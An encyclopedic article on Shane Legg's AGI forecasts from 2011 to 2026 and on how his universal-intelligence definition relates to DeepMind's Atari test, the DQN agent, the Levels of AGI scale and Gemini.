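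*DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a related warning by the Google DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute in September 2026, they wrote that competition could weaken AI companies' incentive to keep their models' reasoning readable. Legg told the *Financial Times* that month that safety must not fall behind capability. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed slowing the release of the most advanced models without pausing it, and Legg called this "worth considering". The DeepMind Institute's home page, introducing an essay by Legg and his two fellow directors, describes thinking about AGI's implications as urgent. Legg made the same plea in his thesis, but he and his fellow directors now expect AGI soon.

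### Forecasts from 2011 to 2026

Legg gave no date in his thesis, but in 2011 he told Kruel that, assuming no global catastrophe, he saw a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. On the last day of that year, he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his prediction unchanged. The prediction was a log-normal distribution with a long tail of late dates, a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028.

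These two forecasts share a central date but differ in confidence. A log-normal curve with that peak and mean, measured in years from the end of 2011, puts 80% of the probability between about 2021 and 2036. The answer to Kruel puts the same 80% between 2018 and 2050.

In the same post, Legg expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would solve simple new problems. After eight years, a LessWrong commenter judged that researchers had rudimentary versions of each ability but that nobody had tried to combine them. Another later suggested that Gato, a single network DeepMind presented in 2022, fit the description. Gato could caption images, chat and control a robot arm, but it didn't process sound. Legg's forecast was roughly right, though a few years early.

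Kruel had also asked what milestone would indicate that human-level AI was within five years. Legg suggested a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding from one to another. He thought people would then be "getting close". General-purpose models partly met this description in late 2026, when they mastered unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. But those games use simple coloured grids, and the scores don't measure transfer separately.

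Legg repeated his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. In a later interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, he said the estimate was for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after that. Full AGI would also match exceptional human achievements, such as new scientific theories. He still gave 50% in the *Financial Times* interview of September 2026.

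Legg kept the same date for fifteen years, but the probabilities suggest that his forecast changed. If he had kept his curve from December 2011 and only ruled out the years in which human-level AI failed to arrive, then by September 2026 he would have given it roughly a one in four chance of arriving by the end of 2028. His answers to Kruel would imply only about 15%. He actually gave 50%, so he had either become more optimistic about the near future or was forecasting something easier than in 2011. "Minimal AGI" may well be easier to reach than the "human-level" intelligence in Kruel's question, a term Legg had called rather vague.

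Recent evidence gives some support for greater optimism about the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. Forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics were among the furthest off, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

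Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to say AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had both declared its arrival after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to 凤凰网, Legg doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, under which an AGI can do most economically valuable cognitive work.

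## From the definition to DeepMind's general learning agents

In 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, Legg told Kruel that people would be getting close to human-level AI once a machine could learn a wide range of games from raw perception. By the end of 2013, DeepMind had a program that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen, with changes in the score as its reward. Universal intelligence can be summarized in similar terms, as one agent acting in many environments with reward as its only instruction. Papers and talks from the time support part of the view that DeepMind was an attempt to build what Legg's thesis had defined. Much of the rest depends on interviews that the founders gave ten or fifteen years later, when they knew how things had turned out.

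The definition was a goal for engineers from the start. In their 2005 abstract, Legg and Hutter also used it to describe the machines they hoped for, which would cope with many different situations. So Legg aimed to build general agents five years before DeepMind existed.

### Legg's London years

After his doctorate, Legg became a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, a group at University College London that studies how brains compute. It was an unusual place for a theorist of AIXI. His Halloween talk of 2009, a free event that the UK Transhumanist Association held at Birkbeck College, suggests why he went there. In the abstract, Legg asked what had become of AI's original goal of creating an "intelligent machine", and argued that the field needed a better theoretical foundation. Legg planned to cover these topics, in this order:

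1. What intelligence is, and how to formalise it for machines
2. Solomonoff induction
3. AIXI, and its computable approximation MC-AIXI
4. Whether the brain can tell us anything useful for building an AI
5. Whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea

Most of this summarizes the thesis. MC-AIXI was new, as Veness and colleagues had posted their paper only that September. The brain also now had its own heading. Legg was looking for a practical way to build the kind of agent he had defined, and he thought neuroscience might provide one.

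In August 2010, Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists Legg's talk as "Universal measures of intelligence" and Hassabis's as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". The titles suggest different starting points for the company they founded that year.

The blogger Bayesian Investor, who was in the audience, thought Legg's talk was the most interesting of the conference. According to the blogger's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Legg presented an early version of the AIQ test, which could run MC-AIXI on more than 1,000 environments, and said that much of the work was from the previous week. He argued that the test could be trusted because different subsets of the environments gave roughly similar results, and because a person who tried a few of them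 found some easy, some very challenging and some too hard to understand. The blogger hoped that yearly scores would show how fast AI was approaching human ability, but also worried that someone would use the test to breed superhuman programs, which is close to what Legg had proposed in his thesis.

The talk is the best evidence that the definition still mattered to Legg when DeepMind began. There is less evidence about how he met Hassabis. tianpan.co (2026), a blogger's retelling of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, says they met at the Gatsby Unit in 2009 and that Legg's attempt to formalise AGI was part of his appeal. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, says they met at a lecture on AI safety. Both may describe the same occasion, but both are second-hand accounts of a book published sixteen years after DeepMind's founding.

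### Fifty-five Atari games

DeepMind's first famous result used a test that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues had built at the University of Alberta. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012, published in a journal in 2013) describes the test, which connects learning programs to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977. An agent sees the 160-by-210-pixel screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Its reward is usually the change in score.

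Bellemare and colleagues wanted tests that were varied, interesting and free of the experimenter's own bias. Atari games were free of that bias because their designers had made them for people to play. To avoid tuning their methods to the test games, the researchers adjusted them on five games and then tested the methods on 50 others, chosen at random from 123 suitable ones.

The best learning programs of the time beat simple baselines, such as holding down one button, in 40 of the 55 games. In Tennis, the best policy was in effect to avoid losing points by never serving. Programs that tried out possible futures in the emulator did better than both the learning programs and the baselines in 49 games, but they needed about 15 seconds to choose each action. Even with a perfect model of the game, no program could search every sequence of actions, because there are about 10⁷⁵ ways to press the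 controls in a single second.

The opening paragraph of Bellemare and colleagues' paper names Hutter's 2005 book and Legg's thesis among the theories of "big" artificial intelligence behind the search for general competence. This is the clearest documented connection between the thesis and DeepMind's early work. But Bellemare and colleagues didn't adopt Legg's measure. They thought AIQ and the anytime test had some potential, but that sufficiently interesting classes of environments were hard to specify. In their view, both tests needed much more work to be as practical as a large set of games made for people. Joel Veness, one of Bellemare's co-authors, had designed AIQ with Legg.

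The formula for universal intelligence gives Atari games almost no weight, so it offers little reason to test agents on them. A small cartridge holds 2 kilobytes, or 16,384 bits. On any ordinary reference machine, even if one could compress a game to half that size, its weight in Υ would be less than 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁰, and all 500 games together would make no noticeable difference to an agent's score. The Atari test follows the informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but drops the formula's weighting by simplicity.

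Dropping it brought back a problem that Legg and Hutter had solved by limiting each environment's total reward to 1. Atari games score on different scales, so Bellemare and colleagues had to convert each score s:

z = (s − lowest reference score) / (highest reference score − lowest reference score)

The choice of reference scores can determine which method ranks first. In the space game Zaxxon, the best simple baseline scored 2 points and one learning method scored 3,365. When scores were measured against the baselines, this one game made that method look far better on average, but the median over all games showed no such lead. The choice of reference machine can similarly change how Υ ranks agents.

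### How DQN learned from pixels

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented DeepMind's solution, the Deep Q-Network or DQN. It combines Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring, with a neural network. A table of estimates would need an entry for every possible screen. The network instead takes the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and gives one estimate for each action. It learns in a loop:

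1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and otherwise acts at random. The random share falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.
2. It stores what it saw, what it did, the reward and what it saw next, and keeps the latest million of these records.
3. It draws 32 records at random and calculates a target for each, y = r + γ · (highest estimate for the next situation), where r is the reward and γ discounts the future.
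4. It adjusts the network so that its estimates move towards the targets.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the network's estimate for firing a torpedo is 10 points in total. The shot earns 1 point, and the best next action has an estimate of 9.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so the estimate for firing rises slightly.

The random draws in the third step are called experience replay. Successive frames of a game are almost identical, and the agent's current choices determine which frames come next. If moving left looks best, nearly all the new examples will come from the left of the screen, and the network can get stuck. Mixing in older experience makes this less likely.

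Mnih and colleagues used the same network design, learning rule and settings for all seven games, with one exception. The agent normally acted on every fourth frame, but in Space Invaders it acted on every third, because the lasers blink at a rate that would otherwise have made them invisible to it. During training, the researchers turned every gain into a reward of 1 and every loss into −1. This allowed them to use one learning rate for all the games, but the agent couldn't tell a large gain from a small one.

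| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The third column covers two earlier methods that learned from hand-designed features. DQN beat both in every game, though an evolutionary method with a hand-made object detector had a higher best score in Space Invaders. DQN did worst against the human expert in the last three games, which require a long-term strategy.

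In February 2015, *Nature* published a larger study, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, in which an improved DQN learned 49 games, with about 38 days' worth of play in each. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* called it the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" that learns everything from pixels to actions in one process. The improved DQN beat the earlier learning methods in 43 of the games and scored above 75% in 29, on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. On the same scale, DQN's 2013 results were 560% in Breakout and 6% in Seaquest.

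The researchers trained a separate network for each game. By Legg's definition, DQN was still one agent, because Υ measures an agent that starts afresh in each environment and whose policy includes how it learns. However, the milestone Legg described to Kruel also required the machine to transfer its understanding from one game to another, which DQN didn't do.

For years, agents failed at a few games. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that in 2020 an agent succeeded in 57 games using a "meta-controller". The agent, DeepMind's Agent57, used this controller to choose how much to explore and how heavily to discount the future. Legg and Hutter had rejected a fixed discount rate in 2007 because different tasks need different horizons, and DeepMind's engineers ran into the same difficulty in practice.

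### Citations and colleagues

The 2013 paper has 26 references, none of them to a work by Legg or Hutter, and neither Legg nor Hassabis is among its seven authors. Its description of an agent that exchanges actions, observations and rewards with an environment isn't evidence of Legg and Hutter's influence, because they took that description from reinforcement learning. Several of DQN's technical choices also go against their theory. DQN discounts rewards geometrically, which Mnih and colleagues call the standard assumption. AIXI plans with models of its environment, but DQN has no such model. DQN also explores by acting at random, which AIXI never needs to do. The 2013 paper is connected to Legg's thesis only through the Alberta article.

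The *Nature* paper has 19 authors, including Legg and Hassabis. It cites *Universal Intelligence* for the claim that developing many competencies with a single algorithm is a central goal of general AI. It also compares experience replay to processes in the hippocampus, which Hassabis had studied, whereas the 2013 paper cited a 1993 report on robots as the source for replay. These links to the founders' earlier research were added after the method already worked, and may simply reflect the broader readership of *Nature*. The citation of *Universal Intelligence* shows that DeepMind had publicly linked DQN to the definition by 2015, but it doesn't show that the definition led anyone to DQN.

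The thesis's influence on hiring is easier to trace. Veness had worked with Hutter on MC-AIXI and with Legg on AIQ before he helped build the Atari test. He and Marc Bellemare, the Atari article's first author, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) lists Veness at DeepMind, with an email address that begins with "aixi". David Silver, who co-wrote both DQN papers, had also worked on MC-AIXI with Hutter. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a shorter paper on that agent, lists Silver at University College London in July 2010. Two more DQN authors, Alex Graves and Daan Wierstra, had been doctoral students at IDSIA when Legg was there. Hutter joined DeepMind later.

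### Neuroscience, games and deep learning

Hassabis had his own reasons to want general AI. According to tianpan.co, he found in his doctoral research that people with damage to the hippocampus have trouble imagining new experiences as well as remembering old ones. He concluded that a general intelligence needs an internal model for simulating possible futures. *Book review*, a LessWrong post, quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", the circle in which Legg was well known. Legg had suggested the term "AGI" years before Hassabis used it in the title of his 2010 talk, but by then Hassabis could have picked it up from many people.

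Discussing his book in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby says that Hassabis learned chess at four and wrote the software for the best-selling computer game Theme Park at about sixteen. Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at the 2010 summit and talked to him about bishops and knights before mentioning his company. O’Reilly's *Demis Hassabis* quotes him as saying that games are "just our training domain" for algorithms meant for real-world problems. Legg held the same view, and it's hard to say which of them persuaded the other.

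Reinforcement learning also reached DeepMind through Silver, who had founded a games studio with Hassabis in 1998. According to the same blogger's retelling, Silver read the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in 2004 and then did his doctorate with Sutton at the University of Alberta, where Bellemare and colleagues later built the Atari test. DeepMind would probably have treated reward as the basis of learning even without Legg's work on intelligence.

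DQN scored highly because it used deep learning. Volodymyr Mnih, its first author, completed a thesis at the University of Toronto in 2013 on networks that label aerial photographs. DQN reused code from AlexNet, the Toronto network that had transformed image recognition the year before, and Mnih and colleagues cropped the screen to a square because that code required it. The general test existed before DQN. The earlier learners in the table had the same games and the same kind of reward, but they relied on hand-designed features, and the best of them scored 6 in Breakout, against 168 for DQN.

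Legg may well have agreed. The scenario for the early 2020s in his 2009 talk relied on deep belief networks and knowledge of how the brain learns from reward, not on a scaled-down AIXI.

| Feature of DeepMind's programme | Does the definition explain it? |
|---|---|
| Aiming at general ability | Largely, though Hassabis wanted the same thing for other reasons |
| The same agent and settings in many tasks | Yes, through an Atari test whose designers cite the thesis |
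| Reward as the only instruction | Partly, since reinforcement learning already worked this way |
| Video games | No |
| Neural networks and experience replay | No |
| Geometric discounting, and no model of the environment | No, it points the other way |
| Special projects such as AlphaFold | No |

DeepMind also built systems that weren't general agents, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg says that he doesn't think such systems are likely to be on the path to AGI, and that a large organisation takes up important opportunities when it finds them.

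### From a universal scale to a human one

In the same 2023 interview, Legg said his work on universal intelligence had "clarified the nature of intelligence" for him as the ability to perform well in many different domains. He no longer thought the work settled how to measure that ability, because the reference machine was a free parameter and its choice was "an unresolved part of the whole problem".

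Legg's solution was to use human intelligence as the reference point, because it is known to exist and to be powerful, and machines that matched it would transform the economy. He told Patel that one could imagine setting the reference machine to emphasise the kinds of environments people live in. This keeps the form of the old definition but gives up its claim to be neutral between all possible worlds. In practice, he no longer calculated anything with the formula. He wanted a broad set of tests of what people can typically do, with human results for comparison. If a machine passed them all, people should try hard to find a task that it still failed. If they couldn't, he would call it an AGI.

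*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and six colleagues, turned this approach into a scale. It rates how well a system performs, and separately whether it is narrow or general:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
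| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The paper puts Deep Blue at level 4 among narrow systems, and the ChatGPT of 2023 at level 1 among general ones. These ratings are closer to most people's judgement than Υ, which gives Deep Blue a score of almost zero. Legg kept one principle from his thesis, that a system should be judged by what it can do rather than how it does it. But percentiles, like IQ scores, don't show how far a machine outperforms people. All systems that outperform the best humans fall into the same top level, whereas the universal scale could in principle rank them.

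Legg's "minimal AGI" is a different standard, which only requires a system to match what most people can do. According to Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, he meant to avoid setting the standard too high or too low. For example, a system that surpasses people in languages and general knowledge but can't keep learning from experience would not qualify. In Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, Legg described current systems as uneven in this way and therefore wanted to assess each kind of ability separately, whereas a single total like Υ would hide the gaps.

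His employer has used other definitions. Google (2025) described AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, which Legg wrote with Hassabis and James Manyika in September 2026, uses a stricter definition. Constantin reports that it defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain and says that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks. Hassabis gave a similar definition in an interview transcribed on Versolexis. He said that DeepMind had "always been very consistent" in using the human mind as its standard, because the brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. This may be true of Hassabis, but it doesn't fit Legg, whose measure made no reference to the human mind and who describes a change in his own thinking.

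The institute's purpose is also only loosely related to the definition. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reports that the institute aims to make complex research accessible to the public and to show a range of opinions. Besides the introduction, the first essays on the DeepMind Institute's website cover economic policy, the transparency of AI reasoning, utopian thinking and a framework for testing the most advanced models. They continue the last chapter of Legg's thesis, where he asked people to prepare for very capable machines, more than the chapters on measuring intelligence.

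### Gemini and the original plan

DQN learned each game from scratch, using the consequences of its own actions. Google's Gemini models first learn to predict text and other data, most of it made by people, and learn from rewards for good answers only later in training. Legg told Patel in October 2023, about six weeks before the first Gemini came out, that DeepMind was training its new models in roughly the way many others did, with some techniques of its own.

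Legg saw this as a vindication of his thesis. AIXI adds search and a reward signal to Solomonoff's ideal predictor. He said that once you have an extremely good predictor, a powerful general agent is "just sort of another step", and large language models are very good predictors. Patel pointed out that the thesis mentions a test of intelligence based on compressing text and filling in missing words, which is close to how developers now train language models.

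Gemini's training resembles AIXI more than DQN, DeepMind's first success, does, because DQN doesn't predict what it will see. But Solomonoff's predictor needs no library of human writing, because it starts with every computable hypothesis. The theory implies that a good enough predictor would provide most of what a general agent needs, but it doesn't suggest training one on text from the internet. DeepMind's history is evidence of this gap. According to *Book review*, the company underestimated around 2019 how much models would improve with size, and fell behind for a while as a result. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence".

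In 2023, Legg thought that prediction alone would not be enough. His example was a famous move by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016. The move was unlikely based on the human games AlphaGo had learned from, but searching ahead showed that it was very good. Legg didn't expect language models to go truly beyond their training data until developers added powerful search.

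He also thought they lacked a kind of memory. A model can immediately use whatever is in its current context, and it slowly absorbs general patterns over trillions of words of training, but it has no memory in between, like the kind that lets a person hear a name and remember it the next day. Legg said the hippocampus does this in people.
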